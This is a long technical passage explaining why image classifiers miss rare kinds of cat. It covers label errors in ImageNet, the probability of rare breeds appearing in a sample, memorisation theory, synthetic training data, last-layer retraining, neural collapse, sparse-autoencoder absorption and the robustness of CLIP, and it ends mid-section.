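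Confusing tabbies with tiger cats does little harm to a detector that adds up the probabilities of the five domestic cat labels, because both count as cats. Tigers mislabelled as domestic cats do more harm. They make up perhaps 5% of the training pictures under those five labels, while the network is also trained on over 700 correctly labelled tigers. Some tigers will therefore probably raise the "tiger cat" score and be detected as domestic cats.

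### How wrong labels distort the score

The validation pictures came from the same process and have the same faults. If a quarter of the 50 "tiger cat" validation pictures are tigers, a perfect detector would correctly reject about 12 of the 250 pictures that count as domestic cats. Its measured recall would be about 95%, and a detector that had learned to accept tigers could score higher.

Some labels are much worse. An expert who checked the validation pictures for Kisel and colleagues found that only one of the 50 labelled "black-footed ferret" shows that species, while 80% show domestic ferrets. Every validation picture labelled "canoe" shows a kayak, although the training set does contain canoes. The training set also contains 797 of the validation pictures under a different label, so a network that has memorised the training copies gets them wrong. Removing these and the other exact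 duplicates raised the accuracy of one ImageNet network from 85.6% to 86.6%.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 validation pictures with a team of seven trained annotators. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including the labels on the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing described by any of the 1,000 labels. A third of the pictures should have had more than one label.

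They then scored existing models against both sets of labels, leaving out the pictures with no valid label. The last column covers the 2,763 pictures whose single correct label differs from their previous one.

| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels | Pictures whose one label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, a chat model that accepts pictures | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |
| SigLIP 2, a vision-language model | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% |
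| EfficientNetV2, trained on ImageNet's labels | 87.1% | 88.2% | 36.7% |
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet's labels | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |

Part of the rise comes from easier scoring, because any valid label now counts as correct. That cannot explain the last column, where each picture still has only one right answer and the order of the models is reversed. The order probably reverses because networks trained on ImageNet's labels have learned some of the mistakes in them, and the original test scored those mistakes as correct.

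The corrected labels are not final either. In an earlier check, the annotators reviewed difficult pictures on which they and the chat model GPT-4o disagreed, and they accepted or added the model's answer about half the time. All seven annotators come from Europe, and Volkov and colleagues warn that the annotators may have misjudged unfamiliar things, such as the abaya, a loose robe worn mainly in the Middle East and North Africa. Where annotators live can therefore affect which objects are included in a category, as well as which pictures a search returns.

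### The arithmetic of a rare breed

Even a perfectly fair selection process with no wrong labels would miss some cats. Suppose that one cat picture in 1,000 shows a hairless cat, and that someone draws n cat pictures at random. The probability of drawing no hairless cat is

$$(1 - 0.001)^n = 0.999^n$$

If one in 1,000 cat pictures shows a particular kind of cat, a random sample of n cat pictures has a 0.999^n chance of including none of that kind and an n × 0.001 × 0.999^(n−1) chance of including exactly one. For 1,300 pictures, about as many as ImageNet has for one label, these chances are 27% and 35%.

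| Cat pictures | Average number of hairless cats | None | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 1.3 | 27% | 35% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| 6,500 | 6.5 | 0.1% | 1% | 99% |

A collection needs about 3,000 pictures to have a 95% chance of including at least one hairless cat, and about 15,700 to have the same chance of including at least ten. Real collections can include fewer, because a search for "Persian cat" may return no hairless cats however many results someone keeps.

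A category also has many rare subtypes, including unusual breeds, poses and settings. If there are 50 of them, and each appears in one in 1,000 pictures, a training set of 1,300 pictures will lack 14 of them on average. Those 14 make up only 1.4% of cats, so their absence would barely affect the score on a test set drawn in the same way.

A classifier can also recognise rare kinds well in pictures from the collection it was trained on but poorly in pictures from elsewhere. Liu and Burghardt (2026), in *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes*, trained a ResNet-50 on camera-trap pictures of 48 kinds of animal. Over half of the pictures showed domestic cows before they limited the number of pictures of each common kind. The classifier correctly labelled 99.2% of held-out pictures of the rarer kinds, but only 48.3% of pictures of nine of those kinds from another collection.

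The first figure is probably too high, because nearly identical pictures from one burst could end up in both the training and the test set. New surroundings lower accuracy for common animals too, so the second figure does not measure the effect of rarity alone. Each rare kind of animal here also had its own label, whereas a rare cat breed shares the label "cat" with other breeds.

### Why it can pay to memorise one picture

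If the 1,300 pictures in the example don't include several hairless cats, they most likely include just one. The network then has only that picture from which to learn the whole subtype. Feldman (2019) built a theory around such cases in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*

The theory treats each category as a long-tailed mixture of subtypes, with a few common and a great many rare. It assumes that a network can't do well on many of these subtypes until it has been trained on at least one example of each. An example that is the only one of its kind may come from a subtype that is rare but still matters, come from one so rare that it will hardly ever appear again, or have the wrong label. The network can't distinguish these cases from a single example.

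Memorising a useless example costs little, while ignoring a useful one means failing on every other member of its subtype. A network that aims for the fewest errors should therefore memorise both. Feldman proved that, in this model,

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau \times (\text{one-off examples that the network gets wrong})$$

where the examples are those that occur once in the training set, and τ is the cost of getting one of them wrong. If α is the frequency of a subtype and n the number of training examples, then

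$$\tau = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

Multiplying α(1 − α)^(n−1) by n gives the probability of drawing a subtype exactly once, as in the hairless cat calculation. So τ is the average frequency of the subtypes drawn exactly once.

For example, suppose that for every subtype with a frequency of one in 1,000, there are 100 subtypes with a frequency of one in 100,000. In a set of 1,300 pictures, about 22% of the one-off examples come from the more common subtypes. Nearly four in five are almost useless for learning, but the average one-off example still represents a subtype that makes up about one in 4,500 cat pictures. If a classifier ignores hundreds of such examples, the missed cats add up.

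Feldman's illustration uses 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 examples, with the frequency of the i-th most common subtype proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their subtype. With ten categories, the lowest possible error rate is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

Anything that limits memorisation should therefore reduce accuracy most on rare subtypes. Feldman points to training methods that protect privacy by preventing a network from depending on any single example. With one such method, a network was 82.7% accurate on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8% without it. Feldman's theory also predicts that compressing a network, for instance to fit it on a phone, will reduce accuracy more on rare groups than on common ones.

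Feldman assumes that getting one member of a subtype right makes the network more likely to get the others right. In Allen-Zhu and Li's multi-view theory, the network instead memorises accidental details of a picture, which don't help it with new ones. Both can happen in practice. A network might remember a picture of a Sphynx by the cat's bare skin, which would help it recognise other Sphynxes, or by the carpet beneath the cat, which wouldn't.

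### How much real networks depend on single pictures

To test the theory, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how much a network's answer for a training picture depends on having trained on that picture. The memorisation score of picture i is

$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\text{right on } i \mid \text{trained with } i) - P(\text{right on } i \mid \text{trained without } i)$$

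If 95% of networks trained on a Sphynx picture label it correctly, but only 10% of networks trained without it do, the picture's score is 0.85. A picture of an ordinary tabby would score close to 0, because networks learn to recognise it from other tabby pictures.

Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures, because retraining networks without each picture in turn would take far too long. For any one picture, about 1,400 of the networks had trained on it and 600 had not, so Feldman and Zhang could use the same 2,000 networks to score every picture.

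About 32% of the training pictures scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered accuracy on new pictures by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. Visual inspection showed that the high-scoring pictures were a mixture of unusual examples, outliers and mislabelled pictures, as the theory predicts.

Feldman and Zhang also looked for individual training pictures that helped with individual test pictures. They counted a pair if the training picture had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of a right answer on the test picture by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 pairs, involving 1,462 test pictures, 1,298 of which depended strongly on only one training picture. In most pairs, the two pictures clearly looked alike.

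Some of these pairs may be near-copies, such as two photographs from one session, and those would be weak evidence about rare subtypes. But Kisel and colleagues found only 269 validation pictures with a near-copy in the training set, so probably only a minority of the pairs are near-copies.

The effect is modest. The 1,462 test pictures are 2.9% of the test set, and the memorised third of the training set added only 0.8 percentage points more accuracy than a random third. But a test set drawn from the same source as the training set may understate the effect, because very rare subtypes hardly appear in it. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also finds it unclear how far the theory's assumptions hold for typical datasets.

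*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a network can also combine rare features that it has memorised separately. If so, memorising one picture of a Sphynx and one of a cat in the snow could help it recognise a Sphynx in the snow.

### Can generated pictures fill the gaps?

If a collection has no Sphynxes, its owner could generate a thousand with a text-to-image model. However, *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models make worse training data than older ones, even though they produce convincing photographs of almost anything.

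They chose 200 ImageNet labels, including tabby, Persian cat and Egyptian cat, and used 13 downloadable models to generate 500 pictures per label from the label's name alone. They trained a ResNet-50 on each generated set and tested it on real photographs. The last column shows accuracy on new pictures from the same generator.

| Source of training pictures | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on generated pictures |
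|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 (2025) | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The networks learned well from their training pictures, since they recognised new pictures from the same generator. But the training pictures showed too little of the variety within each category. Newer generators tend to put the object in the centre of the frame, clearly visible, against a plain or blurred background.

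Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured this using density and coverage. Density is high when many generated pictures lie close to real ones in CLIP's representation. Coverage is the share of real pictures that have at least one generated picture nearby. Many of the generators that produced poor training data had high density and low coverage, meaning their pictures were realistic but crowded into a small part of the category. This crowding is a more extreme case of the narrowing that Shirali and Hardt found in ImageNet.

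Loss of fine texture was a second problem. Text-to-image models of this kind work on a compressed version of a picture and expand it at the end. Just compressing and expanding the real training photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.5's software lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 70.5%. When the researchers kept only the finest detail in the pictures, the same step lowered accuracy from 51.6% to 37.6%. A network that relies on fur to recognise cats would therefore lose some of the detail it uses.

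More detailed prompts raised coverage and accuracy, especially for generators that had done badly with label names alone, but the textures hardly improved. To write these prompts, the researchers had a chat model describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences, including the background. This method needs real photographs, so someone who has no pictures of Sphynxes would have to make up varied descriptions instead.

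The experiment replaced all the real photographs, which is a harsher test than most people building a cat detector would face. It did not test adding a few hundred generated Sphynxes to thousands of photographs of real cats, which might help even if the generated pictures vary little. Anyone who tries this should measure recall on real Sphynxes, because a network can recognise almost every generated Sphynx and still miss most real ones.

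## Does the network represent the cats that its output misses?

A detector that misses Persians may need complete retraining or only a small change, depending on where it fails. If a Persian and a small dog have the same representation, no last layer can tell them apart. If their representations differ but the last layer gives the difference no weight, changing that layer's weights would be enough.

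Suppose the representation has only two numbers, a for pointed ears and b for a cat's flat face. The last layer computes the score z = 4a + 0b − 2, and softmax turns z into a probability of "cat".

| Picture | a | b | Probability of "cat" | Probability if b's weight is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby | 1 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| Persian | 0.2 | 1 | 23% | 94% |
| Small dog | 0.2 | 0 | 23% | 23% |

The classifier misses the Persian here only because b has a weight of 0. If the inner layers did not respond to flat faces, b would be 0 for the Persian as well as the dog, and the two would get the same score whatever the weights were.

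A useful number can end up without weight because of how the last layer learns. If r_k is the k-th number in the representation, p_j the predicted probability of label j, and y_j is 1 for the right label and 0 for the others, the gradient for the weight that connects them is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{jk}} = (p_j - y_j)\, r_k$$

If r_k is 0 for every training picture, this gradient is always 0, so training never adjusts the weight to fit any label. The inner layers may still respond when a flat-faced cat appears, because their filters detect edges and textures that many animals share.

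### A new last layer for Living-17

Santurkar and colleagues tested how much of the failure on unseen subtypes lies in the last layer. They took networks trained on half of each category's subtypes and retrained only the last layer on labelled pictures of the other half. They then tested the networks on new pictures of those subtypes. On Living-17, ResNet-50's accuracy on those subtypes rose from 58.2% to 86.0%. The last column below shows how much of the original accuracy gap between seen and unseen subtypes the retraining closed.

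| Task | Before retraining | After retraining | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 62.5% | 79.3% | 58% |
| Entity-30 | 51.2% | 77.6% | 69% |
| Living-17 | 58.2% | 86.0% | 81% |
| Non-living-26 | 41.8% | 76.6% | 75% |

The representation therefore contained enough information to label most of the pictures the network got wrong. It did not contain all the useful information, since networks trained from the start on the same pictures did better. The accuracy figures after retraining are also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the best of 13 learning rates by accuracy on the test pictures.

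The classifier had been less accurate on subtypes that were only distantly related to the seen ones. After retraining, its accuracy was about the same for close and distant relatives, so the inner layers seem to produce usable features even for quite unfamiliar subtypes.

These results are hard to interpret mainly because the retraining used the right labels for the new subtypes. The last layer was trained on Persian and Siamese cats labelled "domestic cat", so it could have learned to link each breed to that label separately. It might have learned to label Persians as dogs almost as easily. A useful control would be to retrain the last layer on deliberately wrong groupings and compare the results.

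A new last layer can even pick out categories that the network was never trained to recognise, as it did when Zhang and Bottou transferred a network from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. The 86.0% result on Living-17 therefore shows that the network can distinguish Persians from other animals, but not that it already grouped them with the cats it recognised.

### Birds on the wrong background

The Waterbirds dataset allows a test without new labels. Its pictures show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and a network has to classify each bird as a landbird or a waterbird. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training pictures. The two mismatched groups have only 184 and 56 pictures.

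*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) trained ResNet-50 on versions of this set with different shares of matching backgrounds, then tested each network on ordinary composites and on the same kinds of bird against plain grey. The figures below are for the group on which each network did worst.

| Training pictures with a matching background | Accuracy with backgrounds | Accuracy on plain grey |
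|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The training data for the network in the last row had no birds on the wrong background, and the network mislabelled most images in its worst group. But when the background was removed, it recognised birds about as well as the network trained on an even mix. Its weights were the same in both tests, so it had already learned to recognise birds, although the background had more influence on its output in the first test.

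Kirichenko and colleagues then retrained the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of pictures from each combination of bird and background. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background no longer helped as much with the common combinations. On the photographs of blond and dark-haired celebrities, the same method raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%.

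These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which has many labels for birds, so they may have learned the bird features before they were trained on Waterbirds. To test whether the result depended on pretraining, the researchers also trained a small network from scratch on the pictures that pair an easy digit with a harder object. When the digit predicted the label in every training picture, accuracy on mismatched pairs was 0%. A new last layer could still identify the harder object if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but it did less well on cars and trucks.

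When the digit was wrong in only 1% of the training pictures, however, a new last layer could identify the cars and trucks almost as well as a network trained on them alone. A network's inner layers can therefore represent an object well even when its output seems not to depend on that object. For a cat detector, a few outdoor cats in the training set might be enough for the inner layers to learn to represent cats, even if the last layer still relies on the sofa.

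### When retraining the last layer is not enough

Retraining the last layer corrects a preference for texture less fully. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on repainted pictures. On pictures whose shape and texture suggested different classes, the share of answers that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. A network trained entirely on repainted pictures reached 81%, so the inner layers must account for much of the preference for texture.

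Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks also sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They trained a new classifier on selected features from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests. For instance, an early layer might respond to a Sphynx's wrinkled skin, while later layers drop the signal because it never helped predict the training labels.

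Improving accuracy for one group can also reduce it for another. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) applied the method to pictures of skin lesions, some of which also show a patch. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell so much that overall accuracy dropped slightly.

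The choice of retraining pictures matters more than the retraining itself. Earlier work had reported gains even when the retraining pictures seemed as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* by varying the size of the rare groups, from 5% of the common groups' size to equal size, separately for the initial training and the retraining. Retraining brought clear gains only when its pictures were better balanced than the initial training pictures. When the balance was the same in both stages, retraining was no better than ordinary training on all the pictures.

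So training a new last layer does not by itself establish which features belong to the category. Retraining a cat detector on another thousand indoor tabbies will probably do little to improve its detection of outdoor cats or Persians. Whoever retrains it needs pictures of the cats it misses, and therefore some idea of which cats those are.

### Can one label erase the differences between breeds?

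Training with one broad label does little to keep breeds separate in the inner layers. Late in training, the representations of training pictures with the same label tend to move towards a single point, an effect called neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, training pictures of a tiger cat and an Egyptian cat would have identical representations. Researchers also call this merging of subtypes class collapse.

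The loss favours this merging. For a fixed last layer, cross-entropy is a convex function of the representation, which means that the loss at an average of several points is never more than the average of their losses. If h₁ to h_n are the representations of n cat pictures, then

$$L\!\left(\frac{h_1 + \dots + h_n}{n}\right) \le \frac{L(h_1) + \dots + L(h_n)}{n}$$

Replacing every cat's representation with the average of the cats' representations therefore never increases the loss. But a real network's representations can't take arbitrary values, because the network has to compute them from the pictures, and a picture of a cat has very different pixels from a picture of a ship.

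Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, examined what survives. They merged the ten labels of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as "cat & ship" and "airplane & dog", and trained ResNet-18 on the merged labels until it reached 100% accuracy on its training pictures. They measured collapse with

$$\text{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\,\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

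Here C is the number of labels, Σ_W describes how widely representations spread around the average for their label, and Σ_B describes how widely those averages spread around the overall average. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which is used in place of division. The measure approaches 0 when the representations for each label are very close together compared with the distance between the labels' averages.

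It did approach 0, and the representations formed five tight clusters. But each cluster contained two smaller ones, which matched the original labels. Yang and colleagues used a clustering program to split each merged label in two, then trained a new last layer on the resulting ten groups. With this layer, the network scored over 93% on the original ten labels, about as well as an ordinary ResNet-18. The clustering used no labels for cats or ships, so this result avoids the main problem with the Living-17 test. The smaller clusters remained after 1,000 passes through the training pictures.

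But cats and ships are much easier to separate than two breeds of cat. When Yang and colleagues trained the network on 20 natural groups from CIFAR-100, some similar subtypes merged, such as crabs with lobsters and bicycles with motorcycles, although buses and trains stayed separate from the two-wheelers. The design of the network also mattered, since on the merged CIFAR-10 labels ResNet and DenseNet kept the finer structure but VGG, an older design, did not.

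Collapse does not always happen in ordinary training either. Hill and colleagues found no strong evidence of it on two image datasets and two text datasets, even after training for more than three times the usual number of steps. They started from pretrained networks, whereas Yang and colleagues kept training until collapse was visible, which may partly explain the different results.

Together, these experiments suggest that training with a broad label usually blurs the differences between similar subtypes without erasing all differences within a category. This doesn't harm recognition of familiar breeds, since they all need the same answer, but it may cause the network to miss a new breed if it has dropped the features that would connect that breed with cats.

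### A single unit for cats

The tests so far use the whole representation, but researchers have also looked for categories in single units, each of which produces one number. In the best-known example, *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2012), Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Google and Stanford trained a network on 10 million unlabelled still frames from YouTube videos. The network learned by compressing and reconstructing the frames.

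Afterwards, the researchers searched for units that responded to particular things and found one that responded strongly to cat faces. Newspapers made the network famous as one that had taught itself to recognise cats. Used alone as a detector, this "cat neuron" distinguished cat faces from other pictures with about 75% accuracy. Answering "not a cat" every time would have scored about 65%, because roughly two-thirds of the test pictures showed something else.

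The result was impressive for a network trained without labels, but the unit was a weak detector, even after the researchers had picked the best unit and threshold. One unit's accuracy is weak evidence of how well the whole network represented cats. A classifier such as ResNet-50 bases each answer on 2,048 numbers, and a cat picture that produces a low value for one of them may produce high values for many others.

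### Why a "cat" unit can miss Siamese cats

Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now look for cleaner ones with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small extra network, trained on the representations of a finished network. It rewrites a representation x as a sum of directions from a long list:

$$x \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_m d_m$$

Each direction d_i belongs to one unit of the autoencoder, and a_i is that unit's activation. Training makes the sum match x as closely as possible while keeping most activations at 0. Researchers then look at the pictures that activate a unit most strongly and give the unit a name, such as "bird".

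Training an autoencoder to use few units can make these names misleading. Suppose that every cat's representation contains a direction c, and a Siamese cat's also contains a direction s, so its representation is c + s. An autoencoder with one unit for c and another for s needs both to describe a Siamese cat. If the second unit stands for c + s instead, that unit alone is enough. The "cat" unit then responds to tabbies and Persians but stays at 0 for Siamese cats, although their representations contain just as much of c.

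This is called feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified in a language model by studying spelling in *A is for Absorption*. One unit seemed to represent "starts with S", but it did not activate for the word "short" because a more specific unit for "short" had absorbed the information about its first letter.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in representations of pictures. They trained six kinds of autoencoder on representations from three models, including CLIP, and then linked general units to more specific ones. On 500,000 other pictures, they checked whether the general unit was active whenever the specific one was, and whether their activations rose together.

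Many of the links between general and specific units made sense. One autoencoder grouped several kinds of bird under a general bird unit and divided chickens further into roosters, hens and eggs. But even when a general and a specific unit were both active, the general unit tended to respond more weakly when the specific unit responded more strongly. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption. Some newer autoencoders reduced complete, or "hard", absorption, but soft absorption remained.

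The study probably misses some of the worst cases of hard absorption. For most of the autoencoders, the researchers linked two units only if the general one was usually active when the specific one was. A "cat" unit that never responded to Siamese cats would therefore have no link to the "Siamese" unit.

Units can also respond to more than their names suggest. The bird unit responded to angels, probably because of their wings and feathers. Another unit responded to both swimming pools and billiard tables, apparently because CLIP learned from text that uses "pool" for both.

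Absorption happens in the autoencoder, which researchers add after training, so it does not by itself cause a classifier to miss a cat. But it makes an inactive "cat" unit in the autoencoder poor evidence that the network has failed to represent a cat. Someone checking a detector should also look for more specific units that respond to the same picture.

### Predicting failure from the shape of the representation

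It would be useful to know whether a network is likely to fail on new kinds of picture before anyone collects them. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this from familiar pictures alone. They treated the network's representations of all pictures with the same label as a cloud of points and measured three properties of the clouds. The effective dimension, D, is roughly the number of directions of spread that matter for classification. The effective radius, R, is the size of that spread compared with the distance to the cloud's centre. The utility, Ψ, lies between 0 and 1 and falls when training has compressed the clouds more than necessary.

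For P clouds, these properties determine how many dimensions the network needs to keep the labels apart:

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1 + R^{-2})}$$

More exactly, N_crit is the smallest number of randomly chosen dimensions in which a flat boundary can separate the clouds at least half the time. A low D makes familiar labels easier to separate, but Chou and colleagues suspected that it also means the network relies on few features, which may not suit new pictures.

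The researchers trained several network designs on CIFAR-10 with many settings. All the networks exceeded 99% accuracy on their training pictures and scored between 88% and 95% on the test set. The researchers then froze the inner layers and trained a new last layer on labels the networks had not seen, from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Networks with lower D and Ψ tended to do worse on the new labels, while CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted performance on them only weakly and inconsistently.

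A second test used 20 network designs that each come with two sets of ready-made ImageNet weights. The newer set always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. When one set had both a higher D and a higher Ψ, the researchers predicted that it would do better on each of nine other collections. This was the case for 14 designs, and 92 of the 126 predictions (73%) were right. Choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time, though that figure seems to cover all 180 comparisons for the 20 designs.

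The method did badly on the collection closest to a cat detector's task, the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset of cat and dog breeds. By the printed accuracies, it picked the better weights for only 4 of the 14 designs, while choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right for the other 10. The differences were mostly less than one percentage point. ImageNet has many labels for pets, so pets may be too familiar for this kind of specialisation to matter. The method also failed on the largest network, a transformer, ViT-H/14, where it was right for one collection out of nine.

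Unseen subtypes are a different problem, because the labels stay the same and the network keeps its last layer. When Chou and colleagues kept the labels but added noise or other distortions to the pictures, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. No one has tested whether D and Ψ can predict failures on unseen breeds.

### Sleeping and standing cats

Researchers can also compare the representations of two kinds of cat directly. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, did this for sleeping and standing cats in two networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and the smaller MobileNetV2. They averaged the representations of 100 sleeping cats and scaled the numbers to add up to 1, which gave a typical pattern Q. They scaled the representation of each new picture in the same way, to give a pattern P, and measured how far it departed from the typical one:

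$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P_k \log \frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

This quantity, called KL divergence, is 0 when the two patterns are identical. In both networks, it was nearly the same for standing cats as for other sleeping cats. The measure can detect some differences within a category, because pictures of Turkish roads differed more from a typical pattern for Indian roads than other pictures of Indian roads did. Ponde and colleagues conclude that the networks represent cats in largely the same way whatever their pose.

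But the measure gives only the size of a departure from the typical pattern. Sleeping and standing cats could depart from it by equal amounts in different directions, and a new last layer might then separate them easily. The samples are also small, and the researchers picked the cats for each pose by hand. They did not report how often the networks recognised cats in each pose, so similar divergences do not establish that the networks recognise both equally well. Both poses are common in photographs of cats, so ImageNet's training pictures almost certainly include them. A stricter test would remove one pose from training, then measure the representation and recall for that pose.

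## Do models trained on billions of pictures still miss cats?

Most of the failures in earlier sections came from networks trained on about a million pictures or fewer. Models trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web pictures do much better with drawings, with household objects in odd positions and with breeds that ImageNet does not label. They still do poorly on visual styles missing from their training data, and some fail when an object is turned to an unusual angle. Models that answer questions in words can also recognise an animal but report its usual number of legs when the picture plainly shows a different number.

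### Learning from captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million web pictures and the text that accompanied them. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains*, describe the method. One network, the vision encoder, turns picture i into a representation v_i. A second network turns the caption into a list of numbers of the same length, μ_i. In each training step, CLIP receives a batch of B pictures with their captions and has to match them up. If s_ij is the dot product of v_i and μ_j, which measures how well picture i fits caption j, the probability that CLIP gives to the right caption for picture i is

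$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{e^{s_{i1}/\tau} + e^{s_{i2}/\tau} + \dots + e^{s_{iB}/\tau}}$$

The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy, −log p_i averaged over the batch, with the batch's captions in place of labels. A second loss measures how well CLIP picks the right picture for each caption. Training minimises the average of the two losses by adjusting the temperature τ along with CLIP's weights. This moves a picture of a Sphynx closer to its caption, "our hairless cat on the radiator", and further from the other captions in the batch.

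CLIP has no fixed list of labels. To use it as a classifier, someone writes a short text for each label, such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP compares the picture with each text:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(\cos(v, \mu_c)/\tau)}{\sum_{k} \exp(\cos(v, \mu_k)/\tau)}$$

Suppose the cosine similarities are 0.28 for "cat", 0.25 for "dog" and 0.20 for "sofa", and τ is 0.01. The probabilities are then 95.2%, 4.7% and 0.03%. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because it needs no labelled training pictures for the task.

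CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, can classify images using labels that a user types, such as "Sphynx". They tested it on the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset, whose 37 breeds include 12 kinds of cat, including the Sphynx. Their best model named the right breed more than 90% of the time without any training on that dataset. Detecting cats is easier than naming breeds, because a model that confuses a Birman with a Ragdoll can still correctly detect a cat.

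Li and colleagues report that CLIP struggles with specialised material, such as satellite images and some sets of closely similar objects. One reason is that a bare label contains less detail than the captions CLIP learned from.

### Accuracy beyond the usual trend

A classifier that does better on ordinary test pictures usually does better on unfamiliar ones too. A high score under a distribution shift may therefore reflect nothing more than a good classifier. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two by first fitting a curve, β, to the results of many standard networks. The curve predicts accuracy on the shifted pictures from accuracy on the ordinary ones. The effective robustness of a classifier f is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

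$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

The relationship is close to a straight line if both accuracies are converted to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the shift divides a standard network's odds of being right by three. A network with 80% ordinary accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 4 to 3, or 57% accuracy. A network with 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 3 to 1, or 75%. The second network does 18 points better on the shifted pictures, but its effective robustness is zero because 75% is what the curve predicts for its ordinary accuracy. A third network that scores 80% on ordinary pictures and 70% on shifted ones has an effective robustness of 13 points, because the curve predicts only 57%.

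Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that most techniques meant to improve robustness barely helped on unaltered photos that differed from the training photos. Training on larger and more varied collections was the main exception, but most of the drop in accuracy remained.

CLIP's results were far above the trend. Radford and colleagues compared their best zero-shot model with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ImageNet:

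| Test pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2, a repeat of ImageNet's collection | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R, such as paintings, toys and sculptures | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet, household objects in odd positions | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet Sketch, black-and-white drawings | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A, pictures chosen because they fooled a ResNet | 2.7% | 77.1% |

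If ResNet-101 lies near the curve, CLIP's effective robustness is roughly the difference between the columns, or about 40 points on ObjectNet. The last row exaggerates the contrast because ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong, which puts similar networks at a disadvantage.

CLIP lost some of this advantage when it learned from ImageNet. After Radford and colleagues fitted a new last layer to ImageNet's training pictures, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but its average accuracy on the shifted collections fell slightly. The gain came largely from learning ImageNet's peculiarities, such as which object tends to get the label when a picture contains several.

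### Better learning or familiar pictures?

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to isolate what makes CLIP more robust than an ImageNet classifier. They considered five possible causes: the number of training pictures, the kind of pictures, the use of text during training, the use of text at test time, and the loss that matches pictures with text.

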